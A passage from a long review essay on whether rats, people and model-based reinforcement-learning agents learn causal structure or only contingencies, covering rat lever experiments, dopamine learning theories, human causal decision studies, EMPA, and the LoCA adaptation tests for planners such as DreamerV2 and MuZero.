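Blaisdell and colleagues had counted visits to the feeder in ten-second periods that started with the tone. Bowers and Timberlake (2018), in *Causal reasoning in rats' behaviour systems*, recorded the behaviour of 20 rats every tenth of a second throughout the test. They replicated the original effect. During the tone, rats that had produced it spent about 1.3 seconds less at the feeder than rats that only heard it. But the rats that produced the tone had just checked the feeder, spending about 1.2 seconds more there than the other rats in the ten seconds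 before the tone.

Bowers and Timberlake think that a hungry rat first searches places where food has been and then grabs or bites something the size of its prey, which in this chamber is the lever. A tone that sounds on contact with the lever therefore always comes at the same point in this sequence. Rats whose lever did nothing also searched the feeder, searched less as they took hold of the lever, and then searched again.

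This counts against both earlier explanations. Hungry rats treat the lever as possible prey, so if the rats searched less because they had stopped expecting food, they should not have been so busy with it. And if pressing the lever kept them from the feeder, it should also have kept them from the far end of the chamber, where they spent at least as much time as the other rats.

But all 20 rats had learned the common-cause arrangement, so the experiment doesn't explain why Blaisdell and colleagues' rats searched for food as much after producing the noise, or the first event of a chain, as after only observing it. Bowers and Timberlake reply that those conditions also differed in how strongly the rats had learned to expect food and when they expected it.

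Bowers and Timberlake also raise a problem with the logic of the original test. The light was off when the tone sounded, so a rat that believed the light caused both tone and sugar, and saw that it was off, should have expected no sugar, whether or not the rat had made the tone itself. The tone is informative only if the rat cannot see whether its usual cause is present. They suggest that the rats may have treated light, tone and sugar as effects of something unseen, which would make the chamber much more like the timer box. The same problem weakens Burgess and colleagues' results as evidence against causal reasoning, because their common cause was a sound and the rats could hear that it was missing.

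In their second experiment, Blaisdell and colleagues removed the light bulb before testing because, in a pilot study, the rats that learned the chain did not respond to the tone while the bulb was there. The researchers later suggested that rats distinguish a light that is visibly off from a light they can't check. In a related experiment, Waldmann and colleagues (2012) repeatedly turned on a light that had signalled sugar, but gave no sugar. They covered the feeder for some of the rats during this phase. These rats later searched more after the light than rats that could see that no sugar came.

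Two of the opponents, Waldmann and Dwyer, then worked together on a version of the experiment that might show which explanation is right. Gasalla, Figueroa and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Information (Not) Given*, varied whether the small cup that delivers the sugar moved, empty, behind the cover and during the final test. The cup's movement in the final test should matter if it revives the old response because rats still associate the moving cup with sugar, but not if the cover works by hiding whether sugar came. The rats behaved as the associative explanation predicted. But a causal model that includes the cup as a sign of sugar can also explain the results, so Gasalla and colleagues don't regard them as decisive.

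Several laboratories have found that rats search the feeder less after producing a sound than after hearing one. Rats would show that they understand the difference if they searched less only when the sound and the food had a common cause. Blaisdell and colleagues' evidence for this pattern was borderline in one experiment and came at an unexpected time in the other, and the Cardiff group that includes Dwyer and Burgess has repeatedly failed to find it. So it's quite possible that rats can't understand the difference, though a fair test would need a cause that the rats really could not observe.

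### Rewards that come anyway

A less demanding question is whether animals notice that an action makes no difference. A lever can stop making a difference even though reward still follows presses as often as before. All an experimenter has to do is give the same reward just as often when the animal doesn't press. Psychologists call this contingency degradation, and they measure contingency as

ΔP = P(o|a) − P(o|no a),

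where a is the action and o the outcome. Suppose that in any second in which a rat presses a lever, water arrives with probability 0.1, and that it never arrives otherwise. Then ΔP = 0.1 − 0 = 0.1. If free water now arrives with probability 0.05 in each second without a press, ΔP falls to 0.05. If the free water arrives with probability 0.1, ΔP is 0, although one press in ten is still followed by water.

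Hammond (1980) separately controlled the probability of water in each second with a press and in each second without one. Thirsty rats pressed readily when water depended on pressing, and much less once free water made it equally likely whether or not they pressed. A learner that simply strengthened an action whenever reward followed it would have kept pressing.

The free water could also have reduced pressing by making the rats less thirsty or by keeping them busy drinking. Balleine and Dickinson (1998) controlled for this by training rats to perform two actions that earned different foods, then also giving them one of the foods for free. The rats reduced the action that earned the free food more than the other, which a general loss of appetite can't explain. In preliminary studies, rats with damage to the prelimbic cortex, an area at the front of the brain, did not show this difference.

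Together with outcome devaluation, which shows that rats know what a lever produces, this is good evidence that rats learn the effects of their actions in the modest sense. It is weaker evidence that they have a model, because an agent without one could also learn to stop pressing the lever. Suppose a lever earns pellets and a chain earns sugar, each with probability 0.1 per second, both foods are worth 1, and free pellets arrive with probability 0.1 in every second without a lever press. Pressing the lever and doing nothing then each bring an average reward of 0.1 per second, while pulling the chain brings 0.2 because free pellets keep arriving. A Q-learner with separate estimates for the three choices would learn this by trial and error and give up the lever, without storing which food came from where.

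### Why contingency is not causation

ΔP compares what happens with and without an event, regardless of why the event happened. The light's ΔP is 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64 for someone who watches the timer box but 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 for someone who works the switch at random, and only the second figure measures the light's effect.

An animal's own actions can mislead it in the same way. Suppose a rat's keeper is nearby half the time. The rat presses a lever that has no effect on food in 80 per cent of the minutes when the keeper is nearby and in 20 per cent of the others. Food arrives in half of the minutes with the keeper and in none of the rest. The rat then gets food in 0.8 × 0.5 = 40 per cent of the minutes in which it presses and 0.2 × 0.5 = 10 per cent of those in which it doesn't, so ΔP is 0.3. If the rat calculated ΔP separately for minutes with and without the keeper, it would get 0 both times.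 Schulte and Poupart's lemma guarantees this if the keeper is the only thing besides chance that influences the rat's pressing.

A cause can also have a ΔP of zero. If food arrives every second whatever the rat does, ΔP = 1 − 1 = 0, even for a lever that would deliver food if the free supply stopped. The zero correctly indicates that pressing makes no difference for now, but not how the apparatus works.

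### Looking forward from a cue or back from a reward

Since 2022, researchers have argued over how the brain learns contingencies, and particularly over dopamine's role. Dopamine neurons in the midbrain fire in brief bursts when an animal receives a reward or a sign of one. According to the standard theory, which *Striatal dopamine signals reflect perceived cue–action–outcome associations in mice* summarizes, these bursts signal the difference between the predicted and the actual outcome. This difference is the error term in Q-learning and related methods. It is forward-looking because the brain uses it to improve its predictions of what will follow a cue.

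Jeong and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* that animals learn mainly by looking back from an important event, such as a reward, to work out which earlier events preceded it more often than chance would explain. In their model, ANCCR ("adjusted net contingency for causal relations"), dopamine signals that an event has occurred whose causes are worth learning. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* explains that memory of earlier events fades more slowly when rewards are rare, so the animal searches further back.

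Looking back can be much more efficient. Suppose a sound occurs 100 times, reward follows it 10 times, and reward never comes without it. Looking forward, the sound is a poor sign of reward, with P(reward|sound) = 0.1. Looking back, P(sound|reward) = 1, so the sound is the obvious suspect after only a few rewards. An animal can convert one probability into the other with Bayes' rule,

P(reward|sound) = P(sound|reward) × P(reward) / P(sound).

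In one experiment, Jeong and colleagues gave inexperienced mice drops of sugar solution at random times and measured dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum. On the standard theory, an unpredictable reward should produce a large error from the start, which should then stay the same or shrink as the mouse comes to expect sugar in that place. Instead, the dopamine response to the sugar grew with experience, as ANCCR predicted. A defender of the standard theory could reply that the mice first had to learn what the drops were.

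*Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* further supports the looking-back account. The study found that the amount mice learn from each reward is proportional to the time between rewards. If one mouse gets a cue and a reward every minute and another gets them every ten minutes, the second mouse has a tenth as many experiences in an hour but learns ten times as much from each, so both learn about the same amount in that hour. Standard models, in which every pairing counts equally, predict that the first mouse will learn more.

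In *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, Qian and colleagues (2025) compared the two theories using contingency degradation. Mice learned that one odour, A, led to water. Some mice then received extra water without warning, while others received it after a different odour, C. A made-up example shows why this comparison is informative. Suppose a session contains 40 presentations of A, each followed by water, and 400 other periods of the same length. Suppose also that the experimenter adds 40 extra rewards to those other periods.

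| | No extra water | Extra water without warning | Extra water after odour C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of rewards that followed A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| ΔP for A | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Chance of water in a period without any odour | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

Only half of the mouse's rewards followed odour A, whether or not odour C announced the others. ANCCR works backward from rewards to the cues that preceded them, so it predicts that both kinds of extra water will weaken the response to A. A simple calculation of ΔP also gives the same result for both. The prediction-error theory predicts a difference between them. When A appears, the error is the new prediction minus what the mouse was expecting just before. Unannounced water raises that earlier expectation, which makes the error at A smaller. If the extra water always follows C, a mouse that smells nothing still has no reason to expect water soon,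 so the error at A is not reduced in this way.

The mice licked less after cue A, and their dopamine response to it fell, when the extra water came without warning, but not when cue C came before it. Qian and colleagues concluded that prediction errors explain this effect of contingency, provided the model represents the time between trials suitably. Not every prediction-error model produces the result.

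*Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* defends ANCCR by arguing that mice may partly treat A and C as the same thing, because both lead to water. Looking back, such a mouse would find that an odour of this kind had preceded every reward, which would protect the response to A. The response would not be protected in this way if the water came unannounced. This defence seems plausible and can be tested. If C were a sound that mice had learned to distinguish sharply from A, they should generalize less between the two, and announced water should begin to weaken the response to A. The prediction-error account implies that announced water still would not weaken it.

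*Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events* takes a related approach that defines contingency by comparing the rate of reward during a cue with the overall rate in that place. This approach does not use trials, so researchers do not have to decide how to divide up the time without a cue. Suppose an hour contains ten minutes of tone and 20 food pellets, all delivered during the tone. The rate is then two pellets a minute during the tone and one every three minutes overall, a ratio of 6. Adding 100 pellets evenly over the other 50 minutes raises the overall rate to two a minute and reduces the ratio to 1.

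All these theories describe how an animal might learn that a cue and a reward go together. "Causal" in the name ANCCR refers to a contingency calculated backwards from the reward, and in Qian and colleagues' experiment the mice had no control over the odours. An animal in the timer box that looked back from food would find that the light had been on 82 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent overall. It would pick out the light as a likely cause, just as an animal that looked forward would pick it out as a good predictor. Either animal could still run to the tray after switching on the light itself.

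## Do people learn how the environment works or only what follows what?

People are easier to test than rats because an experimenter can tell them what causes what. In *Decision makers conceive of their choices as interventions* (2009), Hagmayer and Sloman found that people who had read about a situation chose according to its causal structure and treated their own choices as interventions. Someone who has read how the timer box works could reason that switching on the light won't bring food. But the experimenters told these participants about the causes, whereas a reinforcement learner has to learn them from the results of its own actions.

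### A new way to switch on a gene

In *Causal Induction Enables Adaptive Decision Making*, Meder and Hagmayer (2009) left 60 students to work out a causal structure while trying to get bacteria to produce as much vaccine as possible. The researchers told them that two genes, A and B, regulated production, that two substances, L and W, could turn genes on, and that the genes might also affect each other, but not which substance or gene acted on which. The genes were off by default, and each one that came on earned 100 points. On each of 100 trials, a student applied L, applied W or did nothing, then saw which genes came on and how many points this earned.

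For some students the genes formed a chain. L turned on gene A with probability 0.75, and gene A then turned on gene B with probability 0.75. For others, L was a common cause that turned on each gene separately with probability 0.65. W turned on only gene B, with probability 0.75. L was therefore worth almost the same in both arrangements:

chain: 100 × 0.75 + 100 × 0.75 × 0.75 = 131,

common cause: 100 × 0.65 + 100 × 0.65 = 130.

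W was worth 75, so everyone had reason to prefer L, and everyone did. A third group had a common cause with stronger links (0.75 each), which made L worth 150.

Then the experimenters announced a new substance that always turned on gene A. Students made ten more choices, this time without seeing any results. In the chain, the new substance was worth 100 + 75 = 175, because gene A would often turn on gene B. With a common cause it was worth only 100, so students should have stayed with L.

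| Arrangement | Value of L | Value of new substance | Average choices of new substance (out of 10) | Students who later picked the right diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 131 | 175 | 7.8 | 85% |
| Common cause, links of 0.65 | 130 | 100 | 4.2 | 70% |
| Common cause, links of 0.75 | 150 | 100 | 3.3 | 75% |

Overall, 70 per cent of the students who had learned about the chain preferred the new substance, compared with 33 per cent of those who had learned about a common cause.

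A model-free learner has no estimate for a substance it has never used, so it can't explain this difference. A learner that tracks only which genes come on together can't explain it either. With the weaker common cause, gene B was on in 65 per cent of the trials in which gene A was on, so such a learner would expect 165 points from the new substance and switch to it. In Pearl's notation, P(B|A) was 0.65 but P(B|do(A)) was 0. Most students avoided this mistake, which is the same as expecting food after switching on the light by hand.

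In a second experiment, with 48 students, the experimenters removed a gene instead of adding a substance. L was worth 140 in both arrangements, and W, which turned on a third gene, was worth 40. The students then heard that the next bacteria had no gene A. In the chain, L could no longer turn on gene B and was worth nothing, so the students should have switched to W. With a common cause, L was still worth 70. In the chain group, 68 per cent switched, compared with 38 per cent in the common-cause group. A learner using a successor representation would have stayed with L in both cases, because its table would still predict gene B after L.

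However, students could have passed this second test without any causal knowledge. During the first 100 trials, L sometimes failed to turn on gene A. When that happened, gene B never came on in the chain but came on 70 per cent of the time with a common cause. Someone who remembered those trials would correctly expect bacteria without gene A to produce 0 points in the chain and 70 with a common cause. The first experiment is more informative because, in the second, seeing gene A stay off and removing it lead to the same prediction.

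The students' causal knowledge was also patchier than their choices suggest. When Meder and Hagmayer asked the 48 students to draw the causal arrows, only a third drew exactly the right ones. Another quarter or so drew L acting on gene B both directly and through gene A. Students in the chain group valued L without gene A at 38 points on average, when it was worth nothing.

Meder and Hagmayer argue that reinforcement learning can't explain their results even if the learner stores each gene's links to the substances and the points, because the two arrangements differ in how the genes are linked to each other. That is true of the learners they describe, but a learner could also store the order of events. In the chain, gene B came on one second after gene A, while with a common cause both came on at once. A planner that treats "gene A on" as a state would record that gene B often follows it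 in the chain and never does with a common cause, and would then value the new substance correctly at 175 or 100. The timing was a fair clue to the causes, but it also meant that a learner could get the right values by knowing only what follows what.

*Repeated causal decision making* (Hagmayer and Meder, 2013) reports further experiments in which people's existing causal beliefs affected how they interpreted the results of their choices, and the results led them to revise those beliefs. In earlier work by the same researchers, people who started with different beliefs drew very different conclusions from identical results, and then reacted differently when the experimenters changed the system. A table recording only how often each result occurred would be the same for all of them.

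### Whether to blame the mine

Causal beliefs can also affect how much people learn from each result. In a study by Hayley Dorfman and colleagues (2019), described in the Association for Psychological Science's *New Research From Psychological Science*, people imagined that they were mining for gold. They chose repeatedly between a yellow mine and a green one, and each time found either gold or worthless rocks. They knew that someone they couldn't see might interfere. In one condition a bandit sometimes replaced the gold with rocks, and in another a benefactor sometimes left gold.

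Suppose a player thinks a mine yields gold half the time and the bandit interferes on 30 per cent of trials. The player finds rocks. The probability of rocks is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65, so the probability that the bandit left them is 0.3/0.65, or about 0.46. The rocks should therefore count against the mine only a little more than half as much as usual. Gold should count fully, since the bandit never leaves any. With a learning rate of 0.2, gold would raise the player's estimate from 0.5 to 0.6, but rocks would lower it only to about 0.45. With the benefactor, bad results should count for more than good ones.

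People's choices followed this pattern. They learned less from bad results when the bandit was present and less from good results when the benefactor was. In *Causal Inference Gates Corticostriatal Learning* (2021), Dorfman, Tomov and colleagues note that in their earlier work, a Bayesian model best explained how people divided the credit.

Discounting the rocks helps a player once the bandit leaves, but it doesn't help in choosing between the mines while he robs both equally often. A mine that yields gold half the time pays out on only 35 per cent of trials while he is there. A player who averages the results will expect 35 per cent to continue after he has gone, whereas a player who has separated the mine's yield from the bandit's thefts will expect 50 per cent. An agent needs this kind of knowledge to cope with a changed environment, according to Richens and Everitt's theorem. But the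 players learned about the bandit from the instructions, so the experiment shows that people use causal beliefs while learning from rewards and is weaker evidence about whether they would have discovered him themselves.

### A table of positions or rules about objects

A transition table and a set of causal rules often lead to the same choices in laboratory tasks with a few buttons. Video games separate the two better because they have so many possible situations. A board of 10 by 10 squares with a player and one box has 100 × 99 = 9,900 arrangements, so with four possible moves a transition table needs 39,600 entries. Adding a second, different box raises that to nearly 3.9 million entries. Yet a person can state everything that matters in a few rules, such as "the player can push boxes" and "a box that falls into a hole fills it".

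These two kinds of model generalise differently. If a new level moves the walls and the exit, every state is new to a learner whose states are complete pictures of the board, so its table has no predictions for them. The rules still apply. If boxes become too heavy to push, the learner with the table has to correct an entry for every position in which it might push one, while the learner with rules has to correct only one rule. Rules can also refer to categories, so someone who sees that a green block moves when pushed may guess that it will fill a hole too, because other movable things have done so.

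Pouncy, Tsividis and Gershman (2021), in *What Is the Model in Model-Based Planning?*, tested which kind of model people have. They combined the same planning method with different ways of representing a game, each of which generalised differently. They then compared these patterns of generalisation with those of people playing new games on a grid. The representation that used rules about objects and their relations matched people best. Because the planning method stayed the same, this test isolates the form of the model better than comparing two complete programs would.

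Rules about objects also come closer to the stronger reading of the causal claim, which requires a model to predict the effects of setting variables other than the learner's own action. If an experimenter drops a box somewhere no box has ever been, a player with such rules can predict what will happen when something runs into it. But whether that makes the rules causal depends on where they came from. The rule "the door opens when the green block reaches the edge" is about objects, yet it could be as misleading as the link between light and food.

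### A program that works out the rules of a game

In *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (2021; journal version 2026), Tsividis, Loula and colleagues present EMPA ("Exploring, Modeling, and Planning Agent"), a program that learns such rules by playing. They call the approach theory-based reinforcement learning because the program's model resembles people's intuitive theories of how objects and agents behave.

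EMPA describes a game in three parts. It specifies how each type of object moves by itself, including whether it chases or avoids others. It specifies what happens when two types of object touch (one may push, destroy or pick up the other, for example). And it specifies what counts as winning or losing, such as the last blue object disappearing. Even with only ten types of object, more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ different games fit this scheme. EMPA scores possible descriptions by Bayes' rule:

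P(rules|states, actions) ∝ P(states|rules, actions) × P(rules).

The actions appear only as conditions, so the program never treats its own choices as evidence about the rules. This avoids the self-delusion of the predictor that took its own choice of box as proof that the prize was inside.

EMPA then plays as follows.

1. It looks for pairs of object types that it has never seen touch, since contact between them would tell it most about the rules.
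2. It plans a way to bring about that contact, even if this takes many steps and earns nothing.
3. It updates the rules according to what happens.
4. It uses the most probable rules to imagine the results of possible actions, and searches for a sequence that wins. To make the search manageable, it also gives itself credit for reaching intermediate goals and for getting closer to them.

For comparison, 300 people played games from a set of 90, with 20 people on each game. They knew only which keyboard keys they could use. Every object was a plain coloured block, and the colours changed from person to person, so nobody could recognise a key or a monster by its appearance.

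Tsividis and colleagues measured learning efficiency as

(levels won / levels in the game) × (levels won / steps taken).

EMPA was more efficient than people in about two-thirds of the games and less efficient in about a third. In 79 of the 90 games, its efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's. Like people, EMPA also headed straight for unfamiliar objects and touched deadly ones only a handful of times before avoiding them.

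The comparison with neural networks is now mainly of historical interest because Tsividis and colleagues used Double DQN and Rainbow, model-free programs from the 2010s, and today's programs do far better on unfamiliar games. Double DQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people in 67 games and more than 10,000 times in 22. In a game called Bait, where the player pushes boxes into holes to reach a key, EMPA won all five levels in under 1,000 steps. Double DQN took 250,000 steps to win two levels and won no more within a million. In another game, it failed the last level because the shape of the obstacles had changed slightly.

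The gap shows how much a learner gains from the right assumptions, but not how much of that gain comes from causal knowledge. EMPA starts with a list of the objects and their positions, and it also explores and plans differently from the networks. When Tsividis and colleagues replaced its planned exploration with random actions, it failed on many games, about as often as Double DQN did. They didn't test EMPA with a different kind of model while keeping its exploration and planning the same.

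EMPA also starts the game with its most important causal knowledge built in. Its assumptions are that the whole state is visible, that objects affect each other only on contact, and that contact between the same two types always has the same effect. In the timer box, it would correctly rule out the light as a cause of the food, because the two don't touch. For the same reason, it would wrongly rule out the light in the other box, where the light does release the food. Tsividis and colleagues grant that EMPA might not do as well in environments that fit its assumptions less closely. They also leave open where people's own assumptions come from and whether a machine could acquire them from experience alone.

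### Good descriptions of the situation

A sceptic can accept these results and still deny that people learn causes, because people's flexibility may come from how they describe the situation. Suppose a learner describes a game by what is next to the player instead of by the whole board. It can then store an ordinary transition, such as "if there is a box on my right and I press right, we both move right", and use it on any board. One could rewrite each of EMPA's rules about contact in this form. The learner would then generalise as flexibly as people do, even though its model contained only what follows what.

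Other evidence suggests that people don't always generalise by learning a better model. *Abstract strategy learning underlies flexible transfer in physical problem solving* reports three experiments in which people learned strategies "rather than generically better world models". For example, people who had learned to catapult an object did so again only where a catapult would help. They also allowed for the weights of objects they had never handled. They evidently used some knowledge of physics to do this, but they learned from the task how to solve a certain kind of problem.

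People may also prepare for new goals in advance. According to *Preemptive Solving of Future Problems* (2025), people pursuing one goal mentally simulate how they would pursue others and store the resulting predictions. If one of those goals later becomes the real task, they can act without new planning or experience. In a game, they might therefore seem to be reasoning from the rules on the spot when they are using a stored prediction. The simulations require a model, but a good transition model would be enough.

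The sceptic's learner has trouble only when a familiar event comes about in an unfamiliar way. Even if its description of the state includes how the light came on, a light it turned on itself is a new state, and it needs some trials to learn what to expect there.

The experiment in *Causal reasoning in a prediction task with hidden causes* (Ortega, Lee and Stocker, 2015) comes closest to testing this directly. Five students saw two boxes, one with four white balls and the other with three red balls and one white. The all-white box started on the left, but a computer swapped the boxes a quarter of the time. Then either the computer or the student picked a box, and the student bet on the colour of a ball drawn from it. The computer always picked the box with more red balls, and students could learn this only by watching.

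During training the boxes were transparent, so it made no difference who had picked. In the test they were opaque. If the computer now picked the left box, the boxes must have changed places, and the ball would be white with probability 1/4. If the student picked the left box, the pick gave no information about a swap:

P(white|left) = 1/4, but P(white|do(left)) = 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 1/4 = 0.81.

A student who gave probability f to the colour that came up lost −log₂ f points. This betting rule encouraged honesty because giving the true probabilities minimised the expected loss. For example, a student who gave white a probability of 0.81 would lose about 0.3 points if the ball was white and 2.4 if it was red.

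Four of the five students bet very differently depending on who had picked the left box, and their bets were roughly correct. They couldn't have copied these bets from training, because a student who could see the balls would naturally have picked the all-white box each time, and so would remember drawing only white balls after their own picks. To get 0.81, the student had to combine what each box contained with how often the boxes changed places.

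Ortega, Lee and Stocker conclude that the students made the distinction from the start, because their average bets in the first 100 trials of the test were close to those in the last 100. But the students picked the box themselves in about half of those first trials, and they saw the colour of the ball each time. A learner with a good description of the state could have learned to bet this way within those 100 trials. Bets on the first few picks, preferably from many more than five people, would be better evidence.

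In a stricter test, one group of people could watch the box in which a timer controls both light and food, while another group watched the box in which the light releases the food. Both groups would see food 82 per cent of the time when the light was on and 18 per cent when it was off. Each group would then take out the bulb and keep watching. Food would still come half the time from the timer box, but only 18 per cent of the time from the other. Finally, they would put the bulb back, switch on the light by hand for the first time and bet on whether food would come.

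People who had worked out the causes would give food a probability of about 0.5 with the timer box and 0.82 with the other. People who knew only what follows what would have seen food follow the light equally often with both boxes, so they should bet the same on either box. If the period without the bulb affected their bets, it should raise bets on the timer box, which had given them more food. Higher bets on the other box on that first trial would therefore be hard to explain without causal knowledge.

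## Do artificial agents that plan pass the same tests?

Researchers often judge agents that plan by how much experience they need to master a single task. This is a poor guide to whether an agent has a usable model, because better exploration or better image encoding also speeds up learning. *The LoCA Regret* (Van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) therefore adapted reward revaluation for artificial agents. LoCA stands for local change adaptation.

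### An exit that loses its worth

The test environment has two exits, T1 and T2, at opposite ends. Reaching T2 always earns a reward of 2, while reaching T1 earns 4 at first and 1 later. An agent can enter the zone around T1 but can leave it only through T1. The experiment has three phases.

1. The agent trains all over the environment while T1 is worth 4, until it stops improving. It learns to head for T1 from almost everywhere.
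2. The reward at T1 drops to 1. The agent now starts every attempt inside the zone around T1, so it experiences the new reward but sees nothing of the rest of the environment.
3. The agent trains all over the environment again. At intervals, the experimenters pause its learning, start it roughly halfway between the exits and record where it goes.

The second phase is like putting the lever learner directly into the rooms. An ideal planner would head for T2 from the start of the third phase. The measure of how far an agent falls short of this is

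regret = Σ (1 − f) × n,

where f is the share of test runs that end at T2, n is the number of training steps between checks, and the sum runs over all the checks.

The test detects planning rather than fast learning. In a small grid world, a program that stored single steps in a table and fully recomputed its values had a regret of 0. Its regret stayed at 0 when van Seijen and colleagues made it learn ten times more slowly, or added irrelevant details that gave it five times as many states to learn. Q-learning had a regret of about 39,500 steps.

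Van Seijen and colleagues also tried models that jump several steps ahead by predicting where the agent will be if it keeps behaving as usual. Regret was about 1,700 with a one-step model, 24,900 with a two-step model and 34,800 with a five-step model. The agent with the five-step model did no better than when it skipped the first two phases. As with a successor representation, these models' predictions depend on the agent's habits, and its habit was to go to T1.

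The next test of MuZero used a task in which a car with a weak engine can either climb a hill (T1) or come almost to rest at the bottom (T2). At its best setting, MuZero had a regret of 2,240 steps, compared with 7,300 for a model-free program. Without the first two phases, MuZero's regret was 15,210. It had evidently learned a lot in those phases that it could reuse, but its planning was still some way from ideal, even on a simple task.

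### Why old experience misleads a planner

Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, made the test pass or fail. An agent passes if, during the second phase, it performs close to the best possible from starting points everywhere while still training only around T1. They tested PlaNet and DreamerV2, two well-known planners of the time that learn models from images. PlaNet uses its model to search for a good sequence of actions. DreamerV2 uses its model to generate imagined experience and trains a policy on it, much as Dyna does. The task was to move the tip of a jointed arm to one of two targets. Both agents mastered the task in the first phase but failed the test in the second.

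The cause was the replay buffer, a store of past experience from which such agents draw random batches to train their models. In the second phase, a large buffer still held many experiences in which T1 was worth 4. Emptying the buffer when the reward changed didn't help, because the agent then trained only on experience from around T1 and its network lost what it had learned about everywhere else. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. It happens because a neural network stores all its predictions in the same weights, so training on one region can alter the predictions for others.

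Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023), in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, found that DreamerV2 with a large buffer predicted a reward of about 2.5 at T1 at the end of the second phase. The reward there had fallen from 4 to 1, so a model that averaged its data would predict 2.5 if half of its data on T1 were out of date (0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1). T2 was worth only 2, so a planner that used this model correctly would go to T1, the wrong exit. With a small buffer, DreamerV2 predicted the right reward at T1 but had forgotten the reward at T2.

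To fix this, they made the agent delete the oldest memory from the same neighbourhood as the new experience, rather than the oldest memory overall. They defined neighbourhoods by training a network to place two states close together if a single action leads from one to the other. With this change, PlaNet, DreamerV2 and a version of Dyna with neural networks all came close to the best possible performance in the second phase. In the car task, the Dyna agent needed only about 30,000 memories, whereas the ordinary buffer had held 4.5 million.

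*Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup, 2024) instead gives the agent a separate "partial model" for each part of the environment. When the reward in one part changes, the agent clears and retrains only that part's model. This method also allowed PlaNet and Dreamer agents to adapt. Rezende and colleagues criticised a different kind of partial model, one that predicts only part of what the agent sees.

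Both remedies let parts of the model change separately, as the entries in a table of single steps already can. PlaNet and DreamerV2 also predicted one step at a time, but their networks couldn't change one prediction without disturbing the rest. A model can therefore predict single steps and still lack the separate parts that make a transition model look like a causal one.

An agent with a good model can still fail the test. Wan and colleagues tested a simple program that planned with a table of single steps and updated only the value of the state it was in. It failed because what it learned about T1 never changed the values of the states it wasn't visiting. It earned less than a model-free program, which kept going to T1 for a reward of 1 while the planner mostly wandered back and forth and earned nothing. Wan and colleagues think a similar weakness partly explains MuZero's result.

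### When the robot's body changes

These experiments changed rewards, but changing transitions is a harder test. Alver and colleagues proposed a version of LoCA in which the zone around T1 also becomes slippery. But the best exit from outside the zone still changes only because T1 has lost most of its reward. The slippery floor makes the model harder to learn but, unlike swapping the corridors, doesn't test whether an agent can work out the consequences of a changed link.

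Yang, Thompson and Konidaris (2026) changed the transitions much more drastically in *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained DreamerV3, the successor to DreamerV2, to make a simulated two-legged robot walk, then weakened the robot's motors and compared ways of managing the replay buffer. One agent trained on its full history, another trained only on its latest 10,000 steps, and a third kept a more varied sample of its past. The table gives each agent's score after the change, averaged over five runs.

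| Change | Full history | Recent steps only | Varied sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| All motors permanently at half strength | 177 | 323 | 387 |
| One motor permanently dead | 232 | 404 | 418 |
| Motors alternate between full and half strength | 481 | 290 | 484 |
| No change | 936 | 735 | 816 |

Forgetting helped after a lasting change and hurt when the old conditions kept returning. Yang and colleagues explain the trade-off with a simple estimation problem. Suppose an agent wants to estimate a quantity that has shifted by an amount M. It has n₁ old observations and n₂ new ones, all with noise of variance σ². The best weight to put on the old data is

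(σ²/n₂) / (M² + σ²/n₁ + σ²/n₂).

With 10,000 old observations, 100 new ones and a variance of 1, this weight is 0.99 if the quantity hasn't changed, about 0.5 if it has shifted by 0.1, and 0.01 if it has shifted by 1. An agent that doesn't know the size of the shift can't choose the right weight.

An agent may be able to detect a change in its environment from its own prediction errors. In *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, Yang (2026) set up DreamerV3 to monitor its model for a sudden rise in prediction error. The agent detected a doubling of gravity within 200 to 1,000 frames, with no false alarms before the change. In the main comparison, Yang triggered the response at the moment of the change, without waiting for the agent to detect it. Under doubled gravity, an agent that dropped its old data averaged 414, compared with 351 for one that started a new model and 260 for one that kept all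 its data. But when gravity rose by only half, the agent that kept its data recovered to about 900, while the one that dropped it levelled off at about 716.

The robot could collect new experience wherever it walked, whereas an agent in LoCA must combine new experience from one region with old knowledge of the others, so dropping old data would make it forget T2. Researchers are also working on buffers that keep both old and new data. *ARROW* (2026), for example, describes a DreamerV3-style agent with one buffer for recent experience and another for a random sample of its whole past. Yet *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) concludes from the LoCA results that building a model and planning with it doesn't guarantee that an agent can revise the model selectively. It adds that LoCA's single change of reward is too narrow a test to show that an agent that passes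 has this ability.

### A model built only for choosing well

MuZero's model differs from Dreamer's in what it learns to predict. The model has three parts, described in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019).

1. One network turns what the agent has observed into a hidden state, which is a list of numbers.
2. A second network takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the reward and the next hidden state.
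3. A third network takes a hidden state and predicts its value and which actions the agent is likely to choose there.

Training adjusts all three together so that the predicted rewards, values and choices match the real ones several steps ahead. The hidden state doesn't have to resemble the real state or contain enough information to redraw the screen.

This freedom can make an agent fail at revaluation. Suppose both boxes in the lever example hold a reward of 10. A model trained in this way could use the same hidden state for the red room and the blue room, because they have the same value and call for the same action, and still predict every reward perfectly. But if the agent later found box 1 empty, it couldn't tell which lever leads to that box. A model that also had to predict the colour of the room would have used different hidden states for the two rooms.

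MuZero used such a model to match AlphaZero, a program that is given the rules, at Go, chess and shogi. In Go, it still matched AlphaZero when both searched for about 100 times longer per move than MuZero had in training, so its model must be accurate well beyond a few moves. Extra search helped much less on Atari games.

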